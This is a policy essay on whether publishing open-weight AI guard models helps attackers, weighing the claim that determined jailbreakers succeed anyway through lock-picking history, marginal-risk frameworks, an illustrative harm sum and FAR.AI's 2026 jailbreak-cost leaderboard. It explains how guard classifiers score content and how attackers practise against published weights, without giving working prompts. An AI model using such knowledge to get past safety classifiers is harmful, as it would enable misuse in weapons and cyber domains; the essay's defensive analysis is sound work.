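# Publishing the weights of AI safeguards: the argument that determined attackers succeed anyway

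## What an open-weight safeguard is and what was disputed in November 2025

A *safeguard* is any measure a company uses to try to keep its public AI system from helping with harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. One kind of safeguard is training the main model to refuse such requests. Another is a *guard model*, or safety classifier, a separate and usually much smaller AI model that checks what users send in and what the main model sends back. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and others have released guard models for anyone to download, and one such release set off a dispute in the autumn of 2025.

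Attackers can also download an open-weight guard model and practise getting past it in private. Some defenders of publication accept this but argue that determined attackers get past safeguards anyway, so a published guard model mainly helps ordinary developers stop people who would give up at the first obstacle.

### How a guard model works

A company might run a homework helper on a large language model. A guard model first labels each pupil's message as allowed or not allowed under a set of written rules, the *policy*. If the message passes, the main model writes a reply, and a guard model checks that too. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that most commercial deployments now use guard models on both input and output, and explains why checking only one is not enough. An input check cannot catch a reply that goes wrong later. For example, a harmless question about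 the toxicity of a pesticide can lead to an answer that drifts, several paragraphs in, towards how to make one. An output check needs the question as context, because "Sure, here is the recipe" can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asked for.

The label can be very simple. Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023) writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds the codes of the rules that the text breaks. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the probability of "unsafe" as the first word serves as a score.

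*Shieldstral* (2026), the technical paper on Mistral's guard model, has a clean version of the arithmetic. The deployer poses a yes/no question about a piece of content, for instance whether it promotes violence. Call the model's raw score for the answer "yes" *a* and its raw score for "no" *b*. The safety score is then

s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

which always lies between 0 and 1. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, the score comes to about 0.88. Mistral's researchers set the threshold at 0.5, so this content counts as a violation. A company that set its own threshold at 0.9 would let the same content through.

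A low threshold stops more harmful requests but also produces more *false positives*, harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. It might block a nurse who asks about overdose limits, for example. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's researchers criticize some earlier guard models for giving only a verdict, which left deployers no threshold to adjust. Their own model gives a probability. The Qwen team at Alibaba instead lets deployers adjust strictness through a third label, "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that a strict deployer can treat such cases as unsafe and a lenient one can treat them as safe.

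The guard model does nothing beyond this. The company decides whether its software then cuts the reply short, replaces it with a refusal or sends the exchange to a human reviewer.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting an AI system that gets past its safeguards. With a chat model without guard models, a jailbreak only has to defeat the training that makes the model refuse. If guard models check both inputs and outputs, the prompt also has to pass the input check, and the model's reply has to pass the output check. A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single behaviour, while a *universal jailbreak* unblocks a whole class of harmful requests.

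### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers. Outsiders have *black-box access*, which means they can send inputs and see outputs. The developer can monitor their use and close their accounts. When the developer publishes the weights, the model becomes *open-weight*. Anyone can then run it privately, look inside it and modify it, which is called *white-box access*.

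Open weights give honest developers practical benefits. Inan and colleagues released Llama Guard's weights so that others could use it without paying for a service with limited bandwidth, and could retrain it for their own needs. The moderation services they compared it with offered neither option. A company that runs its own guard model can also keep its customers' messages private instead of sending them to a third party. An attacker gets the same freedoms, and can try as many prompts as his hardware allows without anyone seeing the failures.

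No one can recall a model's weights once they are published, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes of open-weight models in general. A developer that finds a flaw in a published guard model can release a better one, but the old copies stay in circulation, and every company using the old version has to switch to the new one itself.

This is easy to confuse with a different, better-known worry about open weights. Developers train general-purpose chat models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the evidence, including a team that undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards of such models "effectively meaningless" in CBS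 News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

His remark does not carry over to guard models, because the people a guard model restrains do not control the copy that checks them. The homework company runs the guard on its own server. If a pupil downloads the same model and ruins it, the company's copy still checks his messages. He may, however, learn where the company's copy makes mistakes. The November 2025 dispute was about how much that knowledge helps him and what everyone else gains from publishing the weights.

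A guard model protects only those who choose to run it. Someone who runs an open-weight chat model at home, with no company in between, can leave the guard off.

### The guard models that developers have published

Meta released Llama Guard, built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, in December 2023, and most later guard models follow its pattern. In June 2024 the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners released WildGuard, which labels refusals as well as harm. They published its training data along with the weights (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024, *WildGuard*), which Meta had not done for Llama Guard. Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024 in three sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) extended the line to images. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) lists IBM's Granite Guardian among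 the open guard models with a permissive licence. Meta released Llama Guard 2 and 3 in 2024 and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 in 2025, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper that compares guard models.

Qwen (2025) announced Qwen3Guard on 23 September 2025. One of its two variants, the streaming one, checks a reply while the main model is still writing it, so the deployer can stop the text partway. Earlier open guard models could check only finished replies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard came five weeks later. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), published on 4 August, presents a 3-billion-parameter model for text and images that runs on a single 16 GB graphics card. The newest is HaloGuard 2.0, which the small American firm Astroware released in November 2026. It has 0.8 billion parameters, a fraction of Llama Guard's size, and scores a reply word by word, as Qwen3Guard's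 streaming variant does.

Anthropic, a large developer, protects its Claude models with what it calls Constitutional Classifiers, whose weights are not public, as Lenin and colleagues note. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the current version, in which classifiers that use little compute screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. Anthropic therefore offers a comparison with developers that publish the weights of the same kind of safeguard.

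### The release of gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released two guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, as a research preview. The numbers in the names are the models' approximate sizes in billions of parameters. According to OpenAI's model card, the larger one fits on a single H100, a standard data-centre chip. Both are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and deploy them, including commercially.

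Unlike most of their predecessors, the gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as an input each time they run, along with the content to judge, and work through the policy before giving a verdict. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy, but it isn't given the policy itself. To change the rules, the developer has to gather new examples and retrain. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum writes down what counts as cheating for the classifier to apply, and can change the rules by editing that text.

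OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with its partner ROOST, recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the rule, and a few borderline examples. The deployer also chooses whether the model answers with a bare 0 or 1, a verdict with the number of the broken rule, or a verdict with a short justification.

The guide contrasts this with "prebaked" models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose definitions of harm come built in. This slightly overstates the difference, because Inan and colleagues had already designed Llama Guard to take its list of categories as part of the input, and reported some success with swapping in new ones. The newer part is the written reasoning, which lets a deployer see why the model flagged a post and rewrite the rule. Generating this reasoning takes time and computing power, and OpenAI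 concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

The models are based on an internal tool that OpenAI calls Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments of how a policy applies, and uses it in products including ChatGPT Agent and the video generator Sora 2. In sensitive areas such as biology, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner reviews it. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

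An attacker who practises on a copy learns most when the copy is exact, so it matters for the dispute how close the published models are to the internal one. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as "an open-weight implementation of an approach we developed internally". ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* goes further and describes the release as opening up a core component of OpenAI's safety stack, a model already used in important products. OpenAI's test results support the narrower description. They list the internal tool, Safety Reasoner, separately from gpt-oss-safeguard, with different scores, and Safety Reasoner did slightly better on ToxicChat, a public test set of chatbot queries. The published models are probably similar to what guards ChatGPT, but they are not the same models. The weights also do not contain the policy that any particular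 company has written for its own use.

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, had worked with OpenAI for months on testing and documentation, and the two presented the models together at the Paris Peace Forum. They gave overlapping reasons for releasing them. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "safety tools should be available for all to study, modify and reuse". OpenAI also wanted feedback from researchers, and cited the needs of developers who lack enough examples to train a classifier for every risk on their platform. ROOST argued that online safety has too little transparency and too few people with access to good tools, and that closed systems "concentrate risk". It also considered it a benefit that publication is permanent, since the model would be part of a commons that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back".

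OpenAI did consider one danger of release, the misuse of the guard model as a chatbot. gpt-oss-safeguard is a modified general-purpose model, and people can chat with it even though OpenAI advises against that. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) therefore covers tests of its behaviour in chat. OpenAI had added no biological or cybersecurity data in training, so it concluded that its earlier worst-case estimates for the underlying gpt-oss models still applied. The announcement names two limitations, accuracy and compute requirements, but does not mention the separate danger of attackers practising against the guard model.

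A year later, OpenAI chose differently for another classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (16 November 2026) describes a new OpenAI tool that detects child sexual abuse material and is free, but only for organisations that apply and are approved.

### The exchange in *Fortune*

The objection that OpenAI's announcement had left out appeared in *Fortune* on 5 November 2025, a week after the release. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, compared classifiers to security gates and wrote that OpenAI risked "sharing the blueprints to those gates", so companies that installed the new tools might feel safer than they were. She also wrote that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones, an effect known as *transfer*, so the release could conceivably weaken systems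 that do not use gpt-oss-safeguard. When she asked OpenAI's representatives, they referred her to the announcement and the technical report.

David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the Mila institute in Montreal, made the most direct case against publishing the models. He said that doing so "can help attackers as well as defenders", and he expected it to become easier to find ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. He acknowledged that defenders gain something, and he did not say, at least in the words Nolan quotes, that OpenAI should have kept the models to itself. (He and the others said "open-source", though "open-weight" would be more exact.)

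Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute in London thought it was worth sharing how a defence works, even though this "may result in some kind of short-term pain", because in the long run it produces defences that are hard to get around. He also thought OpenAI probably saw little danger to its own main models, since it has other safeguards and employs people to attack its systems and find weak points. He expected the classifier to be useful to small firms that could never train one themselves.

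The article also reported two doubts that have little to do with attackers. The first is that OpenAI may have had a partly commercial motive. Anthropic had been winning business customers, partly on its reputation for strong safeguards, and a free alternative to its classifiers would weaken that advantage. Nolan cites a July 2025 estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that gave Anthropic 32% of the business market for language models and OpenAI 25%. A commercial motive would not change how the release affects security, but it is a reason to check OpenAI's claims about the benefits. The second doubt came from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who feared that wide adoption of OpenAI's standards would end up "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". His objection is stronger against guard models with built-in categories than against OpenAI's, which applies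 whatever policy its user writes, although OpenAI's training still shapes how the model interprets an ambiguous rule.

Robert Trager, codirector of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, conceded Krueger's point that publication gives people who want to bypass classifiers a chance to learn how. "But determined jailbreakers are likely to be successful anyway," he said, so he thought it useful to release systems "that developers can use for the less-determined folks". As evidence, he cited a method that he and his colleagues had recently found by accident, which got past the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. Nolan's article does not identify the method, the models they tried it on or the kinds of request it unblocked.

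## The argument, premise by premise

Robert Trager made his case for publication in a few sentences. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Determined attackers get past safeguards whether or not the weights are public.
2. So publishing a safeguard's weights adds little to what these attackers achieve.
3. Published safeguards let other developers stop less determined misusers whom they would otherwise not stop.
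4. The two groups stay separate enough for this gain to last.
5. Therefore publishing the weights reduces harm on balance.

A *determined attacker* is ready to put substantial time, money or skill into getting past a safeguard. A *less determined misuser* would misuse a system if it were easy but gives up after modest resistance. The difference is one of degree, and many people may fall in between.

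Trager claimed only that release is useful and never mentioned premise 4. But a company deciding whether to publish needs the stronger conclusion, which depends on premise 4. If determined attackers share their methods, less determined attackers soon get through too, and the gain disappears.

### What attackers would manage without the weights

People made much the same argument about locks in the 1850s. Around the time of the Great Exhibition of 1851, the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked two of the most respected English locks, Bramah's and Chubb's. The quarrel that followed was partly about whether anyone should discuss the weaknesses of locks in public. Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), answered that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". They compared the worry to a recent scandal over adulterated milk. Milkmen already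 knew the trick, so exposing it informed only their customers, although timid people had feared it would teach the milkmen.

Hobbs had a stake in the question, since he had brought out new locks of his own. He supplied material for the book and corrected the proofs, while George Dodd put the text together and Charles Tomlinson edited it. That passage offers no evidence of what rogues actually knew, and Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* gives a different view. It points out that an encyclopaedia had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier. Very few people had noticed, "fortunately" for the owners of safes, until Hobbs "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". If that is right, the method was in print for nearly two decades without reaching most of the people who would have misused it.

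Not every determined person succeeded, either. Hobbs opened the Bramah lock, but it took him sixteen days. Another man kept a Bramah cellar-door lock for twelve months, spent his evenings making instruments for it, and never got it open, according to a note in the 1868 edition of the treatise. The note was added at the request of a Mr Smyth, who defended the lock.

The conclusion follows only if premise 1 means that determined attackers already have a high chance of success without the weights, with the time and money they are willing to spend, and on the requests that could do serious harm. It isn't enough that someone eventually gets through, since that is true of almost any security measure. The premise also needs to specify what kind of jailbreak counts as success, because a universal jailbreak gives an attacker far more than a narrow one, and a single success rate may not distinguish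 between them.

The central question is whether an attacker would have acquired the knowledge even without publication, by working it out independently or getting it from another attacker. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls this *counterfactual possession*. The more likely it is, the less harm publication does.

Shevlane and Dafoe's paper came out of a dispute in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Researchers who published similar models replied that malicious people could easily build their own. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released it, partly to show how easy that was. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this reply was too hasty. A government that runs disinformation campaigns may well employ people who can build such a model, but many other wrongdoers have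 neither the talent nor the computing power. They warned against "cherry-picking the most capable actors" and wanted researchers to look at the whole population of wrongdoers.

They also ruled out the argument that another team will soon publish the same thing, which is a popular version of "it will happen anyway". They said a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The same reasoning applies to guard models. Several companies had already released them by the time OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, and any publisher can excuse its own release by pointing to the previous one.

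Premise 2 needs separate evidence. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a six-step framework for assessing *marginal risk*, the risk that an open model adds to what closed models and older technology already pose. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, provides evidence of the marginal risk, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this framework and found six of the analyses incomplete.

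In these terms, "determined jailbreakers are likely to be successful anyway" describes existing risk, not marginal risk. Measuring marginal risk requires comparing how well attackers do against the same safeguard with and without access to its weights.

One example from Kapoor and colleagues shows how much existing and marginal risk can differ. Open image models added a great deal of harm by letting people without Photoshop skills make fake sexual images of specific individuals without their consent. People with some skill had long used Photoshop to do this, so one could have said in 2022 that anyone determined to make such images would manage it anyway. In their other example, the automated search for software flaws, the researchers judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers and defenders already had good tools. Their framework is about models that people misuse directly, which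 a guard model mostly isn't, but the same comparison applies.

Kapoor and colleagues also make a point in Trager's favour in their framework. They warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because the safeguards of closed services fail too. Anyone who opposes publishing a guard model therefore has to compare publication with how well closed safeguards work in practice.

Trager gets from premise 1 to premise 2 by arguing that if attackers already succeed 95% of the time, the weights can raise their success rate by at most five percentage points. This is a good argument about the chance of success, but it doesn't limit how much the weights could help attackers in other ways. Suppose the weights cut the work from sixteen days to an afternoon. The attacker's chance of eventual success barely changes, but he can attack many more systems, and people who would never have spent sixteen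 days may join him. So the claim that the weights add little must also hold for time, cost, and the range of requests that the attack unblocks.

Premise 2 could also be true because an attacker learns very little from a guard model's weights. In that case, it wouldn't matter whether premise 1 was true.

### What other developers gain

Premise 3 depends on the same kind of comparison. It holds only if the guard model reaches developers who would otherwise have run a worse one or none, and stops people who would otherwise have got through. Those people must also fail to get the same help elsewhere.

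Shevlane and Dafoe ask how easily both attackers and defenders could have got something similarly good without the publication. In October 2025 a small firm could already download Llama Guard, WildGuard or ShieldGemma, so gpt-oss-safeguard gave it only the new model's advantages over those, chiefly that the firm could write a whole policy of its own and read the model's reasons. Attackers, too, gained only what the new model offered beyond the guard models they could already practise on. The first few releases probably changed more for both sides than the tenth will, unless a later model is much better or much closer to what a large developer uses privately.

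Shevlane and Dafoe's paper challenges premise 4 more than any other. They describe a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where people are skilled enough to apply what a publication contains but couldn't have discovered it themselves. These people gain most from the publication, because those below the zone can't use the knowledge and those above it don't need it. Trager's two groups sit roughly at the two ends of this scale, so his account omits the people who would gain most from published weights.

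The width of the zone depends on what someone publishes. A scientific insight helps people who could almost have reached it themselves. Weights, according to Shevlane and Dafoe, help people who couldn't afford to train the model. When knowledge takes almost no skill to apply, the zone includes beginners. They call this the "script kiddie" case, after hackers who run attack programs that others wrote. Premise 4 therefore has to mean both that few would-be misusers fall in the zone and that determined attackers don't package what they learn for less patient people.

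The gain also has to last, which depends on how easily the flaw can be fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe recall a second quarrel about locks, in 2003, when a computer-security researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems of offices and apartment buildings. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Computer-security researchers routinely publish flaws, and software vendors can often send out a fix within weeks. The locks had no cheap fix and would have had to be replaced building by building. A published guard model lies between the two, because a corrected version can be released but each company has to install it.

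They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They were thinking mainly of text generators and fake voices, which can exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Guard models are software, so this reason for pessimism applies less to them.

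### Whose safeguards?

The argument mixes together three kinds of system. The first is the publisher's own closed service, which for OpenAI is mainly ChatGPT. The second is outside systems that run the published guard model, such as the homework helper or the video game forum. The third is closed systems that have nothing to do with the release, such as Anthropic's Claude. Attackers could reach this third kind only by transfer.

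The people in the *Fortune* article had different systems in mind. Trager's evidence was a method that worked on the safeguards of major developers' services, such as ChatGPT and its competitors. Mavroudis reassured readers about OpenAI's main models. Krueger meant the published classifiers and others like them. Nolan, with transfer in mind, made the broadest claim, that the release might "make every AI model less secure".

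The usual support for premise 1 comes from the large developers' closed services, but the benefit in premise 3 goes to outside systems.

If a homework company had no guard model before the release, a pupil who wanted forbidden help had to get past only the main model's training to refuse. Once the company installs the published guard, he has to get past both. Even if he has practised on a copy for weeks, his task is no easier than it was without the guard. Publication can hardly do harm on this service, unless the company trusts the guard so much that it takes risks it would otherwise have avoided, such as dropping human review.

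A second company has been paying for a closed moderation service and switches to the free model to save money. Its determined users can now get a copy of the safeguard they need to get past. Krueger's objection fully applies here, and Trager's 95% doesn't count against it unless attackers were getting past the old service about as often. Whether release helps outside systems therefore depends partly on what share of adopters are replacing an existing safeguard, and on how good those old safeguards were.

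The release gives ChatGPT and Claude no new safeguard and, apart from any improvements that come out of outside research, can only weaken the ones they have. Trager's evidence is at least relevant here, because if attackers already succeed very often, their success rate can't rise much. How much it rises depends on how well attacks developed against the published model transfer to these services. ChatGPT is probably at greater risk than Claude, because OpenAI's internal tool is closely related to the published model, whereas Anthropic built its classifiers separately.

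Some failures also do more harm than others. If the forum's guard fails, a post about cheating in a video game stays up, whereas a failure of ChatGPT's safeguards may let someone get help with a weapon. The assessment therefore has to consider how much harm each successful attack does, as well as how many attacks succeed.

### The balance as a sum

To put the two effects on one scale, divide the people who might misuse AI systems into groups. For each group, multiply the number of people (N) by the harm that each success does (H) and by the change in their chance of success. Then add up the results:

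change in harm = Σ N × H × (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₀ is the chance of success without publication and p₁ the chance with it. A positive total means that publication increases harm.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation. Both cases have ten determined attackers, who each do 100 units of harm if they succeed, and 1,000 misusers who are less determined and each do one unit. The cases differ only in how successful the determined attackers are.

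| Case | Group | N | H | p₀ | p₁ | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined attackers mostly succeed already | Determined | 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +50 |
| | Less determined | 1,000 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −200 |
| | **Net** | | | | | **−150** |
| Determined attackers mostly fail at present | Determined | 10 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +300 |
| | Less determined | 1,000 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −200 |
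| | **Net** | | | | | **+100** |

If determined attackers mostly succeed already, publication lowers total harm by 150 units. If they mostly fail now and the weights double their chance of success, publication raises total harm by 100 units. The benefit is the same in both cases, so Trager and Krueger could be disagreeing only about how likely determined attackers are to succeed with and without the published weights.

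With these numbers, the benefit and harm of publication are equal when the determined attackers' chance of success rises by 0.20. If that chance is already above 0.80, it can't rise that far, so publication is the better choice however much attackers learn from the weights. In this strongest form of Trager's ceiling argument, nobody would need to study how useful the weights are to an attacker.

The ceiling gives much less protection when a single success could be catastrophic. Suppose each determined attacker would do 1,000 units of harm and everything else in the first case stays the same. The rise from 0.90 to 0.95 now adds 500 units of harm against a benefit of 200, so publication does net harm. The ceiling alone would guarantee a net benefit only if attackers already succeeded more than 98% of the time. If the requests concern mass-casualty weapons, stopping even 5% of attackers may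 prevent more harm than published guards prevent everywhere else.

A real estimate would need a separate line for each group and each kind of system, because the ten attackers might be working on ChatGPT while the thousand others try the homework helper. The sum also uses a fixed number of attackers, although an easier attack may attract more of them. And it counts only misuse, so it leaves out effects such as a guard wrongly blocking a nurse's question about overdose limits, or the privacy a company gains by running its own guard.

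The two earlier frameworks have similar gaps. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the benefits of publication that are unrelated to security. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk. The sum does weigh one benefit, the misuse that published guards prevent, against the harm, because it counts both in the same units.

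### Three conclusions people draw from "they succeed anyway"

Trager uses the failure of safeguards to justify releasing them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a similar argument about open-weight models in general. Critics want to restrict such models because anyone can train away their refusals. Gomes replies that researchers have done the same to a closed model through its developer's paid retraining service, so restricting downloads leaves the underlying weakness in place and may push users towards unsupervised channels. But he wants openness combined with controls built into the chips that run the models, which goes well beyond what Trager's argument requires.

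Opponents of release can use the same fact to argue that if the safeguards of closed systems already fail this often, developers should not weaken them further. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, whose developers also built a detector for them. When the developers filtered Grover's articles through the detector, the ones that got past were harder to detect, unless the detector then trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "one reason against making the detection system freely available". The objection has force only if closed safeguards still provide some protection. If attacks succeed 30% of the time, there is a lot of protection left to lose, but if they succeed 90% of the time there is little, and an opponent has to argue from the severity of the harm, or from the time and money that attackers would save.

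Some people go further and dismiss safeguards altogether. Schulhoff organised HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attempts to trick AI models. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he says that guard models break under any serious test and don't even discourage attackers. In his live contests against them, people kept going until they got through, even if it took a bit longer.

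This evidence doesn't support his conclusion. People who enter a hacking contest have come to break something, so they count as determined attackers. Their persistence is evidence about premise 1, but it doesn't show what a bored teenager does after a refusal. A bicycle lock that any professional thief can cut still protects the bicycle from passers-by who would have taken an unlocked one, and a film of professionals cutting locks wouldn't disprove that.

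Trager can't accept the dismissal in any case. If safeguards stopped nobody, publishing them would do neither harm nor good, and premise 3 would be false. His argument works only if safeguards fail against one group but stop another.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, had drawn this distinction for the training that makes chat models refuse. They thought such training pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget, because that person can get a model without it. But they thought it effective against "casual adversaries", such as a teenager who wants to generate abusive messages, because ordinary people use finished products, which can have several layers of defence. Of these layers they write, "None is bulletproof, but they don't need to be." They explicitly left out filters that run as a separate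 model, so their essay is a precedent for Trager's reasoning but not evidence about guard models. Jeff Crume, an engineer quoted in IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, similarly calls safeguards in general a losing battle that is still worth fighting.

Schulhoff has a better argument, about the outside systems in premise 3. He sees no point in putting a guard on a company's chatbot, because a user it blocks can put the same question to ChatGPT or download an open model and do as he likes. The teenager, who will make only a modest effort, may be willing to open another website, though ChatGPT has safeguards too and running a model at home takes more work. In the first invented case, the published guard stops 200 people. If 150 of them get the same help elsewhere, the benefit shrinks from 200 units to 50, which only just cancels the extra harm from the determined attackers.

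## Whether determined attackers succeed anyway

Trager's ceiling argument works only if determined attackers already succeed nearly every time. Whether they do depends on what counts as success, and people who say attackers "succeed anyway" can mean very different things.

People who argue that determined attackers succeed anyway may mean only that some jailbreak exists for every system, which almost nobody disputes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, although the company has a commercial reason to claim otherwise.

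But premise 1 also requires that a particular attacker find a jailbreak with the time, skill and money he has, and that the jailbreak give him the harmful help he needs. A prompt that gets a model to explain in general terms how explosives work has beaten a safeguard, but it doesn't help anyone much in building a bomb.

Premise 1 is also true by definition if an attacker counts as "determined" only when he succeeds. Anthropic reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking its current classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Someone using that definition could reply that the testers weren't determined enough, and could say the same after 17,000 hours. Because no result could contradict this version of the premise, it gives no information about how often attackers succeed, which the ceiling argument depends on. Finding that rate requires specifying an attacker's budget,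 hours and skill first, then measuring how often people with those resources succeed.

### The method that worked 95% of the time

The method that Trager cited as evidence can't be matched with any confidence to a published study, and Nolan names none.

Without the study, it is unclear what the 95% measures. It could be the share of harmful requests that the models eventually answered, or the share of single attempts that worked, which would be far more impressive. The choice of requests matters even more, because companies defend some subjects much better than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker says their team can unblock some requests in about ten minutes, while others take far longer because companies have worked specifically on preventing certain kinds of misuse. According to the speaker, this is why a new model can look robust in its developer's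 documentation while people on Twitter are already posting its toxic output. A test made up mostly of poorly defended requests could produce the 95% figure even if the system's biology safeguards held.

His team found it by accident, which supports Trager's view whatever the method was. If researchers can stumble on something like this, someone looking for it may not need much money or time. But Trager spoke in November 2025, and some developers' safeguards have improved a good deal since then.

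### What a jailbreak cost in July 2026

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has tried to estimate the cost of jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared the flagship models of four companies. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, they tried 1,000 that the software picked at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weak points) chose by hand.

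The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Testing every combination on every request would have been impractical, so FAR.AI tested them in stages. A combination that worked on at least half of eight requests in a domain was tested on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, it was tested on the full set of 72. FAR.AI counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set. It only had to do this in one domain, so a "universal" jailbreak might help with explosives and fail in the other four domains.

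| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200, if one exists |

This is strong evidence for premise 1 in the case of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so someone equally experienced would usually need only one or two tries. Even the random search, which requires no expert judgment, found a universal jailbreak for less than the price of a cheap phone.

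The dollar figures are rough. FAR.AI got $58 and $278 by dividing what it had spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its launch post of 29 July, gives a lower figure of $24 for Grok's weakest domain, cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants just one jailbreak and checks that it works reliably. Excluding biology, this is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Cyberattacks, Grok's cheapest domain by the first method, are the most expensive of its four remaining domains by the second. The ranking of the four models deserves more trust than any single price because it is the same under both methods.

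The $14,200 is a minimum, and the reasoning behind it goes roughly like this. Suppose a share *p* of all possible combinations works against a model. The chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is then

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which falls below 5% once *p* is above about 0.003. After 1,000 failures, FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about three combinations in a thousand work, and that an attacker would on average have to go through more than 300 to find one. The minimum depends on how long FAR.AI searched. If it had tried 10,000 combinations without success, the figure would have come out about ten times as high for exactly the same models.

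It also applies only to this pool of attacks. FAR.AI left out every method that adapts to the target's responses, because these require a long and expensive search against each system. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can work especially well against the best-defended models, where fixed prompts tend to stop making progress. According to the launch post, FAR.AI also deliberately held some attacks back. A determined attacker would use every available method and might well find a jailbreak for Fable 5 unlike any combination in the pool.

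In other ways the figures make attacks look too cheap. They apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they include only the companies' charges for each query, not the risk that a company notices hundreds of requests about nerve agents and closes the account. FAR.AI also checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would have helped anyone build a weapon.

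The random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, and the expert found none on Grok 4.5. The launch post therefore goes too far when it says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". The biology result is weaker evidence than the others, though, because it may partly reflect measurement error. When the team compared its automated graders with people's judgments of 600 responses, the graders had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% mark. The errors can't be spread quite that evenly, because ten biology jailbreaks did reach the mark against the older Grok 4.3.

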